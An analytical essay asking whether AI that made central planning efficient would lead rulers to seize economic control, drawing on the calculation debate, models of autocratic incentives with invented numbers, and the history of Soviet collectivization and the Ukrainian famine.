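# Would Rulers Centralize Economic Control if AI Made Planning Work?

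## What is the claim about AI, planning and power?

In a command economy, the state decides most production and distribution by issuing orders instead of leaving them to prices and private contracts. The Soviet Union ran the best-known one for about sixty years. Its planning agency, Gosplan, set output targets for industry and allotted the steel, coal and machinery to meet them. Communist governments in Eastern Europe and China copied the method after the Second World War. Command economies have produced less than market economies do with the same resources, and the efficiency penalty is the share of output lost. If the same land, labour and equipment would yield 100 units of output under a market and 70 under state orders, the penalty is 30 per cent.

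The penalty has a political side. A ruler who takes over economic life ends up governing a poorer country, with less to tax and a weaker army than its rivals, and on a common view this prospect has kept rulers from trying. If AI made planning work, the deterrent would be gone. Spelled out, the claim has four steps:

1. Rulers gain from economic control, the power to decide who may produce, earn and receive goods.
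2. The efficiency penalty has deterred them from taking it.
3. AI removes the penalty.
4. Rulers will therefore centralize the economy, and citizens will lose leverage.

Citizens' leverage over a ruler is their ability to harm the ruler by withholding work, taxes, military service, votes or obedience. A shopkeeper with savings can join a strike or give money to an opposition party and still eat. Someone whose wage, flat and food all come from one office risks losing all three by doing the same. Even a ruler who cares little about economics therefore has a reason to want economic control.

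Most published argument concerns how AI would affect the penalty, a question of economics and computing. Whether rulers would act on the change is a separate question. Removing the penalty would change what they do only if it was what had been stopping them, and there is reason to doubt that it was. Zhou Tianyong, author of *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform*, thinks administrative planning is inefficient but expects it to return in China if the political will for reform is missing.

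### Planning, ownership and control

Writers on this subject often confuse central planning, state ownership and economic control. Central planning means setting output targets and allocating inputs for many producers from one centre. State ownership means the state has legal title to firms, land or shares. Economic control is the power over who produces, earns and receives, and a ruler can hold it with or without the other two.

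Planning, state ownership and state control can occur separately. Large private companies plan on a great scale without a state owner, and Gmeiner, in an account of the old debate over socialist planning, describes firms as nodes of planning within a market. The Trump administration has bought stakes in large American corporations, which The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* (2025) criticises, but a shareholding does not by itself bring output targets. The Chinese state has a good deal of control over the economy, with much less command planning than it once had. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan*, the Chinese term for the five-year "plan" changed in 2006 from *jihua* to *guihua*, a move from prescription to guidance. China Leadership Monitor lists directed credit, subsidised land and energy, and government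 procurement as channels through which the state still steers resources.

If the claim is right, AI would make planning easier. That would increase a ruler's control only to the extent that the ruler needed a plan to get it, and a ruler who can already refuse a loan or a licence may not need one.

### Why planning costs output

The standard explanation of the penalty comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. An economy depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a lorry going back half empty, a machine standing idle or a supplier who delivers late. Each person holds only a small part of this knowledge, and it quickly goes out of date. A central board cannot simply collect it, because the statistics that reach the board lump together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those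 differences. So the people who know the circumstances must decide, and prices coordinate their decisions. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise on tin without having to learn why.

How much AI could help here depends on what one thinks the obstacle is. If it is getting knowledge to the centre, better sensors and computers might solve it. Gmeiner recounts that Yeager took roughly this view in 1994, arguing that a planned economy would be possible if someone could centralize the knowledge that prices carry. Salerno replied that people without private property do not act freely, so the central allocation would still differ from the market's. His objection draws on Ludwig von Mises, whose case against socialism rested on property, and collecting more data would not overcome it. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, reads Hayek more broadly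 still, as arguing for decentralized decisions in general.

### The idea up to 2018

People have hoped that computers would make central planning work for nearly as long as computers have existed. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide cybernetic network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and that the CIA created a task force in response. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who had argued for socialism against Mises and Hayek in the 1930s, later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese retail platform Alibaba, as saying that big data would let us "finally achieve a planned economy".

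These men were talking about whether planning could work. In 2018 an Axios article, *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage*, linked that hope to a worry about tyranny. It quoted Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group and had set up AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. He said that big data and fast computing "allow information to flow very quickly to the center", so central planning could begin to challenge the free market. The article's examples were Chinese surveillance and the social credit system, which monitor people and have little to do with deciding how much steel to make. Nicholas Wright, a neuroscientist who works on technology, told Axios that AI clearly favoured neither democracy nor autocracy. The new systems of control would be costly, and the idea that they would be cheap enough to compete with liberal democracies was "still just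 a bet".

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave that year's fullest version of the claim in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic. He treats democracy as a data-processing system that spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, and dictatorship as one that concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, no centre could process all the information fast enough, which he gives as one reason the Soviet Union made bad decisions and its economy lagged. He argues that machine learning could give centralized systems the advantage, because it works better with more data. A government that pooled the records of a billion people would get better algorithms than one that respected privacy and held partial records on a million. For example, a state that ordered its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical data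 would gain an advantage in genetics.

The medical example supports Harari's argument less than he suggests. Medical research is largely a problem of prediction, so a bigger database helps. A planner running an economy must also find out costs that factory managers would rather hide, and then get the managers to act on the answer. The essay also omits the step about deterrence. In Harari's history, the dictatorships did concentrate power and information, and fell behind as a result. His mechanism is competition between kinds of state, whereas the four-step claim is about a ruler's choice.

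Harari also argues that people would lose leverage if machines replaced them. The people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions lacked political power but were vital to the economy, and people whom machines have replaced would have much less to bargain with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument. A dictator whose obedient AI systems perform the key functions of the state no longer depends on the people who perform them now, and if labour's share of income shrinks, hard work becomes a poor way to regain influence. Both arguments are about automation and would hold in a market economy with no plan, so they are not evidence that *planning* would reduce citizens' leverage.

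### The debate of 2026

By the end of August 2026, Martin Sandbu, the Financial Times' European economics commentator, had revived discussion of planning in the newspapers. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reprints a passage in which he wrote that AI might be the "handmaid" of the planned economy that socialists dreamt of in the last century, rather than bring the more intense capitalism that everyone assumes. INDEP is a network of supporters of democratic economic planning, and Sandbu too presents the prospect as an old dream within reach. The fear of concentrated power has come more from others. Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose 2025 paper with Zoë Hitzig bears on firms, as telling the columnist Thomas Edsall that the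 risk of "extreme concentration", economic and political, was very real.

The Economist, also in August, reported that people in China were discussing "AI communism". *Коммунизм на открытом коде* ("Communism on open source"), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarizes the idea as a planned economy run by AI instead of officials. Models would track purchases and stocks in real time and decide what to make and how much, which would prevent shortages and gluts and soften unemployment from automation. Kirill Pshinnik, a co-founder of the online university Zerocoder, told Kommersant that the main question was who chooses the system's goals, data and criteria of success. He is right, and better calculation does not settle who makes those choices.

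What Chinese economists say is weak evidence of what the Chinese government intends, and not all of their enthusiasm for AI is about planning. *AI Is reviving Chinese Marxist economics* (Varoufakis, 2026) describes Marxist economists who welcome open-source AI in factories because it might keep capital in industry and out of property speculation, which could happen without a central plan.

The economist Craig Pirrong was among those who replied to Sandbu, in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* on the blog Streetwise Professor. One of his three points is that AI can gather only a small part of the information that good decisions require. It would miss, for example, how much a person values leisure over goods, or what workers learn by using a new machine and never write down. This may be true, but human planners and managers also work with incomplete information, and how much AI would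 miss is an empirical question. His point about private information is stronger. Employees know things that their employers do not, and firms build accounting systems and pay schemes to draw that information out. A ministry would also struggle to learn what people know, even with a better computer.

Sandbu expects AI to learn from vast numbers of prices and eventually do better than prices by predicting directly who wants what and who can produce it at what cost. Pirrong's remaining objection is that once AI allocates the goods, the transactions stop and no longer supply data. This is a good objection to a planner who abolishes all trade, but a much weaker one if some trade continues. Pirrong himself brings up electricity. In parts of the United States, a grid operator takes bids and offers from buyers and generators and uses an optimization program to work out who should generate how much,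 at intervals as short as five minutes. A central computer allocates the electricity, but it starts from the bids and offers that market participants submit.

Valentin Boboc, a senior economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, bases his argument on arithmetic. Without money, an economy with 10 goods has 45 possible pairs of goods to trade, and one with a million goods has close to 500 billion. He cites an estimate by Lucas Engelhardt that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion consumers means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take leading supercomputers 10.5 quintillion years. Computers ten billion times as powerful would still take about a billion years.

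These figures are weaker evidence against planning than they seem. With a unit of account, a planner needs only one value for each of the million goods, not the 500 billion exchange ratios between them. The 480 trillion figure comes from multiplying 80,000 goods by six billion consumers to get one equation for each pair, but a planner who paid people an income and let them shop would not have to decide who gets each item. Boboc's better objection, taken from Hayek, is that preferences and costs are not already there to be collected, because people discover them by trading. Boettke and Candela (2023) had already argued similarly that computation cannot replace competitive discovery.

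### Would an efficient plan still be central?

Another difficulty is that a perfect plan might look much like a market. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) imagines production with no human involvement and reworks a result of Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet economist who developed linear programming as a tool for planners. Consumers buy finished goods at market-clearing prices. Production processes turn some commodities into others, and the planner sets the rate of each process to maximize consumption weighted by price. Goods that consumers don't buy directly, such as the engines that go into cars, have no consumer price, so the optimization assigns them a "shadow price".

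Write *p* for the consumer price of a commodity, zero if consumers never buy it, and *λ* for its shadow price, zero if they do. Kantorovich's condition is that no small feasible change in the plan can improve it exactly when some set of shadow prices satisfies two rules:

- for every process in use, Σ (*p* + *λ*)(output − input) = 0;
- for every idle process, Σ (*p* + *λ*)(output − input) ≤ 0.

The sum runs over all commodities. In words, every process in use breaks even, and no idle process could make a profit. Suppose a car sells for 20,000 and its materials, apart from the engine, cost 14,000. The engine's shadow price is 6,000, so a method of making engines that needs 7,000 worth of materials stays idle. Profit-seeking firms facing those prices would choose the same processes.

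McAllester concludes that central optimization of this kind is "essentially equivalent" to a free market with agents pursuing profit. The result describes a resting point but gives no method of reaching it. It also assumes that the planner knows what every process uses and makes, which Hayek thought no central planner could know. Decentralizing the calculation may not decentralize control, because the agents could all be programs on machines that one ruler owns, working towards an objective that the ruler picked.

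*Max*, a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power, reaches a similar conclusion by considering incentives. It argues that planning by quantities would still fail because the people who carry out orders have interests of their own, a problem that ruined the historical systems regardless of how well they could calculate. Planning by prices might avoid this problem. In the version *Max* favours, markets keep running and the AI adjusts prices throughout the economy with taxes and subsidies. Whoever directed the AI could then influence every price in the country, though few people would call this a command economy.

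Viable planning, meaning central planning whose efficiency penalty is close to zero, is a contested supposition. We assume it from here on because the dispute between Sandbu and his critics cannot settle what rulers would do. Perfect planning would change politics a great deal if lost output was what held rulers back, but little if they had other reasons for leaving markets alone or can control an economy well enough without a plan.

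## How does a ruler weigh economic control against output?

A ruler who takes over the economy will probably get a larger share of a smaller total, and may hold office for longer or for less time as a result. A simple formula combines these effects. Let *Y* be yearly output, *t* the share of it that the ruler takes, and *r* the yearly risk of losing power. If that risk never changes, the ruler can expect to last about 1/*r* years, and holding power is worth

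*V* = *tY*/*r*.

The formula gives income ten years from now the same value as income today. Regime durability, meaning how long a ruling group keeps power, is high when *r* is low.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a market economy produces 100 units a year, and the ruler takes 30 per cent of it and has a one-in-ten chance of losing power each year. The ruler gets 30 a year for an expected ten years, so *V* is 300. In a command economy with an efficiency penalty of 40 per cent, output is 60. The ruler takes 40 per cent of that, or 24 a year, with the same risk of losing power, so *V* is 240 and the ruler does better by leaving the market alone.

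But the ruler loses much less from the penalty than the country does. Output falls by 40, but the ruler's yearly take falls only from 30 to 24, while everyone else's income falls from 70 to 36. A large penalty can therefore be a weak deterrent. A fairly small change in *t* or *r* can outweigh it, so the ruler's choice depends a good deal on what determines them.

### Why a ruler takes a share and not everything

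In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. To explain this, Olson (1993) argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that a roving bandit takes whatever he finds and leaves, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" who means to come back every year does better by taking only part of what people produce, protecting the rest from other thieves, and letting his victims grow richer.

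The ruler takes whatever share of national income brings in the most revenue. Higher taxes discourage work and investment, and beyond some rate they bring in less. If that rate is one-third, the last dollar he collects reduces national income by three dollars. He would have received one of those three dollars in tax, so he breaks even and stops there. He likewise spends on roads or public order until the last dollar spent adds only three dollars to national income, of which he gets one.

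McGuire and Olson (1996) prove in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a democratic majority that earns market income will redistribute less to itself than an autocrat would. In Olson's example, the majority earns a third of market income and also collects the tax. Taking the last dollar would cost it two dollars, one in lost tax and one in lost earnings, so it chooses a lower rate.

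On this theory even a selfish dictator benefits from output, so the efficiency penalty ought to matter to him. But Olson adds that this holds only for a ruler who expects to stay in power long enough to collect the taxes. If a factory would sell for 100 and yields 5 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last thirty years gets 150 by leaving it with its owner. One who expects to last ten years gets only 50 that way, so he gains by seizing it. Insecure rulers may therefore confiscate property however badly the state would run it. Even under a secure ruler, owners invest less because no court can hold an autocrat to a promise not to confiscate. A dictator's market economy therefore already produces less than it could.

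### How state orders can raise the ruler's share

Under a command economy, *t* could rise from 0.30 to 0.40 even if the ruler was already taxing the market economy at the rate that brings in the most revenue. Olson explained this in a later book, *Power and Prosperity*, using Stalin's Soviet Union. Stalin nationalized industry, and its receipts went to the state. He also taxed labour in an unusual way, as Woodruff (2001) explains in a review of the book. Workers earned piece rates and paid high prices for basic goods, so the state in effect took most of what they produced up to subsistence and less of anything beyond that.

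Suppose a worker makes ten parts a day. A flat tax of 40 per cent takes four parts and would leave the worker 60 per cent of an eleventh part. A scheme that takes half of the first eight parts and a tenth of the rest collects 4.2 parts and would leave the worker 90 per cent of the eleventh. The state gets more, and the worker has a stronger reason to make more. Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is Now Online* points out that the worker's poverty adds to the effect, because poorer people can take less leisure.

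Olson thought that such a tax was practically impossible where the same laws applied to everyone. Woodruff calls this naive, because a sales tax on goods that take up more of a poor household's budget has much the same effect, as does the American social security tax, which stops at an income ceiling. He is right, and this weakens the case for taking over the economy, because a ruler who can raise *t* through the tax code has less to gain from command. Woodruff also objects to the assumption that autocrats live only on taxes. The relatives of despots often own companies, and a ruling family with large investments in the market would lose more from the penalty than its tax share suggests.

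The penalty may also change over time. Murrell and Olson, in *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies*, estimate that the planned economies did relatively well in the early years after the Second World War, given how much room they had to catch up, and then fell behind. They argue that a dictator with a large stake in output pushes for growth at first, but his subordinates gradually learn to collude and hide information from the centre. Woodruff doubts that this behaviour developed gradually, since ministries were already lobbying and blocking the planners under Stalin. Still, if Murrell and Olson are right that the decline came later, a ruler who expects to last ten years might reasonably ignore much of the damage.

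### How many people the ruler has to please

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) models a leader who has rivals, unlike McGuire and Olson's autocrat. The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is a large part of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members, and the winning coalition a few powerful people.

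A leader can reward supporters with public goods, which benefit everybody, or with private goods such as cash, jobs and monopolies. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can offer each of them $100 in private goods, which they will prefer. If she needs a hundred, she can offer only $10 each, so they will prefer the public good. In this theory, elected leaders have better policies because they have too many supporters to bribe, whether or not they are nicer people.

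In a dictatorship, the winning coalition is an elite coalition of the officials, officers and owners whose support the ruler needs and pays for. Much of the pay comes as rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay, usually from a licence, a monopoly or an office. Economic control gives a ruler more rents to hand out. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors cite Robert Bates's work on African farming. Government marketing boards were the only legal buyers of crops and usually paid less than the world price. To keep farmers producing, governments offered cheap loans, seed, fertilizer and irrigation. Officials could choose who got the fertilizer, whereas a higher crop price would have helped every farmer, including the government's opponents.

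The efficiency penalty therefore matters much more to an elected leader than to a dictator. Suppose her coalition is half the population and receives half of an output of 100. If output falls to 60, she must still give her supporters 50 to keep them from being worse off, leaving 10 for the other half of the country. With the same fall in output, a dictator whose backers had received 5 could double their income and still have 50 left. If AI made planning viable, it would remove this obstacle for the elected leader. But she has less to gain from control than a dictator does, because a leader with a large coalition must spend more of what she collects on staying in office.

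The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal for less than a challenger offers them. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a recorded talk, gives the basic rule: a leader pays the coalition just enough that its members would not do better by defecting to a rival. Let *R* be the leader's yearly budget and *m* the amount she spends on goods for others. Let *v* be the benefit to a supporter from a given amount of spending, and *u* the benefit to someone outside the coalition, who gets only the public goods. The weight that people put on the future is *δ*, between 0 and 1. Leaving out a small term for personal liking, the leader spends the *m* at which

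*v*(*m*) = (1 − *δ*)*v*(*R*) + *δ*[(*W*/*S*)*v*(*m*) + (1 − *W*/*S*)*u*(*m*)].

The left side is what a supporter gets by staying, and the right side is what they get by defecting. A challenger can promise to spend the whole budget this year, but once in power he will spend only *m*, as any incumbent would. He will also choose his own favourites, and the defector's chance of being among them is *W*/*S*.

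This invented example assumes that there are no public goods, supporters care only about cash, and *δ* is one-half. A leader with a budget of 1,000 who needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000 must spend about 503 to keep them. With the same budget and selectorate, a leader who needs 500 supporters must spend about 667. When a leader needs few supporters and many people could fill the role, each supporter is easy to replace, so the leader can keep the group loyal with less total spending.

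Economic control could make loyalty cheaper still. An official who loses favour in a market economy can go into business, but he can't if the state controls every livelihood. This lowers *u* in the equation, so the ruler can spend less on loyalty. The official can foresee this, which gives him a reason to resist the economic control that the ruler would like.

The model does not show directly that control makes rulers last longer. Its incumbents never lose office in equilibrium, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues only conjecture that leaders with small coalitions last longer because they can save what they do not spend and use it to pay supporters in a crisis. That is plausible, but the claim that economic control lowers *r* needs evidence from actual regimes.

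### Why a ruler might turn down growth

Olson's autocrat welcomes anything that makes the country richer. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson model rulers who sometimes block such changes. New technology and institutions often weaken the advantages that keep an elite in power, which makes the elite more likely to be replaced. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

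Suppose an innovation would raise output from 100 to 120 but also raise the ruler's yearly risk of losing power from 0.10 to 0.14. With *t* at 0.30, allowing it would reduce the value of ruling from 300 to 257. The ruler therefore blocks it, even though it would make both the country and the treasury richer every year.

Acemoglu and Robinson find that an elite is unlikely to block development if it is highly entrenched or faces a great deal of political competition. Blocking is most likely between these extremes, when a ruler has some power to lose and might well lose it. The formula gives a rough idea of why. If the ruler is so secure that the innovation leaves *r* at 0.10, allowing it is worth 360. In a very competitive system, a ruler who refuses growth may lose office to someone who promises it. If *r* is 0.20 whether or not the ruler allows the innovation, allowing it is worth 180 and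 blocking it only 150.

Rulers who give up growth for safety may already accept the efficiency penalty of central control, in which case AI planning that removes the penalty will not change their minds. A planning system that works is also an innovation. If it shifted power to the people who built it, or turned the ruler's allies against him, he might refuse it even though it did not reduce output.

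### When removing the penalty changes the decision

The same invented numbers can cover six situations. In the last, private owners keep their firms but the state directs what they do.

| Situation | *t* | *Y* | *r* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market economy | 0.30 | 100 | 0.10 | 300 |
| Command economy, 40% penalty | 0.40 | 60 | 0.10 | 240 |
| Command economy, no penalty | 0.40 | 100 | 0.10 | 400 |
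| Command economy, no penalty, allies resist | 0.40 | 100 | 0.15 | 267 |
| Command economy, 40% penalty, control makes the ruler safer | 0.40 | 60 | 0.06 | 400 |
| Private firms under state direction | 0.35 | 95 | 0.08 | 416 |

If the ruler can choose only among the first three rows, the claim about AI is correct. Without AI, the ruler prefers the market, worth 300, to command, worth 240. AI removes the penalty, which raises the value of command to 400. The penalty was the binding constraint, meaning that removing it changes what the ruler does.

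In the other rows, better planning does not change the ruler's choice. If the ruler's allies resist a takeover strongly enough to raise *r* to 0.15, command is worth 267 even when planning works perfectly, and the ruler keeps the market. If economic control cuts the risk to 0.06, command is worth 400 even with the penalty, and the ruler takes over the economy without waiting for AI. If the ruler can direct private firms, doing so is worth 416, more than perfect planning at the ordinary level of risk.

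A little algebra makes the objection exact. Use the subscript *m* for the market and *c* for command. Command is the better choice for the ruler when

*Y*<sub>c</sub> > *Y*<sub>m</sub> × (*t*<sub>m</sub>/*t*<sub>c</sub>) × (*r*<sub>c</sub>/*r*<sub>m</sub>).

The right side is the break-even output. If the risks are equal, it is 75, so the ruler will switch to command as soon as the penalty falls below 25 per cent, even though planning still produces much less than a market. If allies resist, it is 112.5, and planning would have to produce an eighth more than the market. If control makes the ruler safer, it is 45, and the ruler will accept a penalty of up to 55 per cent. Eliminating a 40 per cent penalty raises command output from 60 to 100, so it changes the choice between market and command only if the break-even output is between 60 and 100.

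The formula leaves out the chance that the penalty itself raises *r*. A poor country may lose wars, and hungry people may rebel, so the penalty could deter rulers more than the table suggests. The formula also leaves out impatience. If the ruler discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, *V* becomes *tY*/(*r* + 0.10), and the market economy and the costly but safe command economy are each worth 150. An impatient ruler gains less from safety and so puts more weight on this year's output.

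### Stalin's information and the rulers at the margin

The economist Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the model of blocked growth, gave a historical version of the objection in a 2023 Project Syndicate essay. The famine of the early 1930s killed five million Ukrainians. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could, so the famine was not caused by a failure to compute the right allocation. He would still worry about putting that much power in one place even if AI could do everything that markets do with information, which he calls "a very big if".

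This is a convincing warning about what rulers would use viable planning for. A better computer would have helped Stalin find more grain. Stalin's case is weaker evidence about what deters rulers, because he had already decided to take control. He may have thought control was worth the lost output, like the ruler in the fifth row of the table. We cannot tell from his case whether other rulers considered the likely loss of output and left their markets alone.

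Someone who fears AI planning can therefore accept all of this about Stalin and still reply that rulers differ. Some would take over the economy however much output it lost, and some never would, but others are close to indifferent, and a smaller penalty will lead them to take over. If the penalty falls from 40 to 20 per cent, every ruler whose break-even output is between 60 and 80 will switch to central control. This can happen even if the penalty isn't the main obstacle for most rulers and planning remains imperfect.

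The reply even has some force against the option of directing private firms. If a command economy cut the ruler's risk to 0.06, it would be worth 400 with the 40 per cent penalty, slightly less than the 416 from state direction. A very small improvement in planning, reducing the penalty to 37 per cent, would raise that value to 420 and change the ruler's choice. With no penalty, it would be worth 667. Rulers can also take over one industry at a time. The penalty is probably smaller in electricity than in restaurants, so a ruler who would never take over the whole economy might still take over the industries where AI had made the penalty small.

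We think this is a good reply, but it establishes only that some rulers would centralize, which is less than the four-step claim needs. How many would do so depends on how many are near the margin, which we can't learn from any model. The reply also assumes that nothing else changes as the penalty falls. AI might also help a ruler collect taxes or watch opponents in a market economy. If surveillance alone cut the market ruler's risk from 0.10 to 0.06, keeping the market would be worth 500, more than a command economy would be worth with no penalty and the old level of risk.

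Rulers also act on the penalty they expect, and they may be wrong about it. In *AI and Political Economy*, Robson and Tosi think that AI will never be able to plan an economy, and warn that politicians who claim otherwise will often be serving their own interests. A ruler who believes such claims would centralize expecting 400 but get 240. By then private owners would have lost their firms, and the ruler might find it risky to return the firms to them.

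## Have rulers seized economic control knowing it would cost them output?

The Soviet government twice had to choose between control and output in its first fifteen years. In 1921 it gave up much of its control over farming because the harvest was collapsing. Starting in late 1929, it took that control back and kept it through a famine that killed millions.

### The retreat of 1921

During the civil war of 1918 to 1922, the Bolsheviks restricted trade in food and ordered peasants to hand over all their "surplus" grain. Peasants who would lose everything beyond what their families ate had no reason to grow more. By 1921, they were sowing about 35 per cent less land than in 1916, according to *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024). The requisitions and the fighting contributed to a famine in which about five million people died, most of them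 in the Volga region.

Peasant resistance and the decline of farming endangered the regime, so in 1921 Lenin declared the New Economic Policy. It brought back markets in agriculture and small-scale manufacturing, while the state kept large industry, the banks and foreign trade. Lost output thus once made a Soviet ruler give up a good deal of control, more because it raised his risk of losing power than because it shrank what he could tax.

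Markevich and colleagues write that the Bolsheviks learned from the failure that they needed more control over agriculture. The retreat did not convince the party that markets were better.

### From the grain crisis to the collective farm

Under the New Economic Policy, the state bought grain from about 25 million peasant households at prices it set. In late 1927 those prices were low and the shops had few manufactured goods to buy, so many of the peasants stored their grain or fed it to their animals. State purchases fell far behind the previous year's. The government could have offered higher prices, as Nikolai Bukharin, the policy's main defender in the party leadership, wanted. Instead, Stalin travelled to Siberia in January 1928 and pressed local officials to seize grain and to prosecute peasants who held it back, treating them as speculators.

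Seizures brought in grain that winter but, like the civil war requisitions, gave peasants a reason to plant less. The collective farm was a way around this. It pooled a village's land, horses and tools, took its sowing orders from above, and had to deliver grain to the state before its members received their share. Peasants could no longer respond to a low price by planting less or selling elsewhere, and officials could collect grain from one threshing floor instead of from each household's barn. *Stalin's Famine*, a research review on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, also says that the state found it easier to take grain from more collectivized areas.

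Forced collectivization began in late 1929, along with the removal of the kulaks. The word meant better-off peasants, but officials also applied it to poorer ones who resisted. The state confiscated their property and in 1930 and 1931 deported about 1.8 million people, many to Siberia and the far north. The deportations removed the people most likely to lead a revolt, and also many of the best farmers. Other peasants slaughtered their animals rather than give them to the collective farms, and more animals died later for lack of fodder. Between 1928 and 1933 the Soviet Union lost roughly half of its horses and nearly half of its cattle. Horses pulled the ploughs, so losing them damaged the grain harvest too.

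Stalin retreated once, in March 1930, when riots were spreading and the spring sowing was at risk. He blamed overzealous officials and let peasants leave the collectives. More than half of all households had joined, at least on paper, and by the summer less than a quarter remained. The campaign then resumed, and by the summer of 1932 the share of households in collectives was above 60 per cent in the Soviet Union and almost 70 per cent in Ukraine.

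### A larger share of a smaller harvest

Official harvest figures from these years are too high, because the government used them to advertise collectivization. Markevich and colleagues correct them using a secret report in which Gosplan told the highest officials what share of each harvest the state had taken. The first two rows below are their figures for Ukraine, in millions of tons of grain, and the other two are calculated from them.

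| | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 23.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Taken by the state | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Share taken | 33% | 43% | 46% |
| Left in the countryside | 15.5 | 9.5 | 4.9 |

The state protected itself from part of the loss by taking a larger share of the harvest. Between 1930 and 1932 Ukraine's harvest fell by 61 per cent, the state's take by 45 per cent and what was left for the peasants by 68 per cent. So even a ruler who cared only about how much grain the state collected was worse off in 1932 than in 1930.

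Procurement from the 1932 harvest left rural Ukraine with about 0.5 kg of grain per person per day, including the seed for the next crop. Soviet guidelines of the time imply a need of 0.78 kg. Without any procurement, rural Ukrainians would have had 1.01 kg. The other republics did not depend on Ukrainian grain, since their own harvest, evenly shared, came to about 1 kg per person per day. Estimates of famine deaths range from 5 million to 10.8 million for the whole Soviet Union, and from 2.6 million to 3.9 million for Ukraine.

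Historians disagree about why so many of the dead were Ukrainian. Davies and Wheatcroft, who wrote the standard economic history of the famine, attribute the high Ukrainian death toll to bad weather in a farming region and find no bias against Ukrainians as such. Markevich and colleagues tested this by comparing 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus over time. Among provinces with the same harvest per head, mortality was higher where Ukrainians had made up more of the population in 1926. A wholly Ukrainian province would have had about 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians, when normal mortality was 21 per 1,000. The size of the harvest made no difference to mortality among provinces with the same Ukrainian share.

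They also found that when two provinces had similar harvests, the state took more grain from the one with a larger Ukrainian share of the population, and that this accounts for about half of the difference in deaths. The bias already appears in the 1928 procurement targets, before the famine. They estimate that famine deaths in the three republics would have been 77 per cent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else.

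No records of famine deaths by ethnicity exist, so the study infers them from where people lived. The pattern also holds among districts within provinces, and in Russia and Belarus, so it is hard to explain by something peculiar to Ukraine. In separate work summarized by Broadstreet, Naumenko found that weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest, and she concludes that collectivization caused the fall.

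### What Stalin knew, and what he wanted

Whether the Soviet leaders knew that collectivization would reduce output depends on the date. In 1929 they expected it to raise output. They planned for a growing harvest in the First Five-Year Plan because they believed that large farms with tractors would outproduce small ones with horses. Bukharin had warned against exploiting the peasants, but the party majority rejected his view.

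By 1932 news of starvation had reached Soviet leaders in Moscow, following the poor harvest of 1931. On 11 August 1932 Stalin wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the grain quotas, and that the government "could lose Ukraine". He lowered the quotas that year, but sent Kaganovich and Vyacheslav Molotov to collect what remained of them. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus so that hungry peasants could not leave. Food aid for Ukraine in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day. In May 1933, during the worst months, Stalin told the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the Soviet state.

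These documents support a political reading, in which the leaders accepted a smaller harvest to gain control of the countryside. Qian (2024), in *The Causes of High Famine Mortality in Ukraine, 1932-33*, adds that more people died where peasants had resisted more strongly, especially in areas with many Ukrainians. The regime may have been hostile to Ukrainians as an ethnic group, or it may have feared the people most likely to rebel. Either explanation means it put its security ahead of the harvest, but it is hard to tell from the statistics which is right, because Ukrainians had also resisted collectivization more than others.

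A second reading is that the leaders wanted grain for industry, to feed new factory workers and to export in exchange for machinery. In July 1928 Stalin spoke of a kind of "tribute" that the peasants had to pay for industrialization. This explains why procurement came first, but not why the state took more from Ukrainians than from others with the same harvest. The two motives are compatible, because a government that wants grain without paying for it must be able to overcome the people who grow it. A third reading is that the leaders acted on doctrine, which held that private farming would keep recreating capitalism. This helps explain the optimism of 1929 but explains less about how the party behaved afterwards, since it had compromised with private farming in 1921 and did so again, briefly, in 1930.

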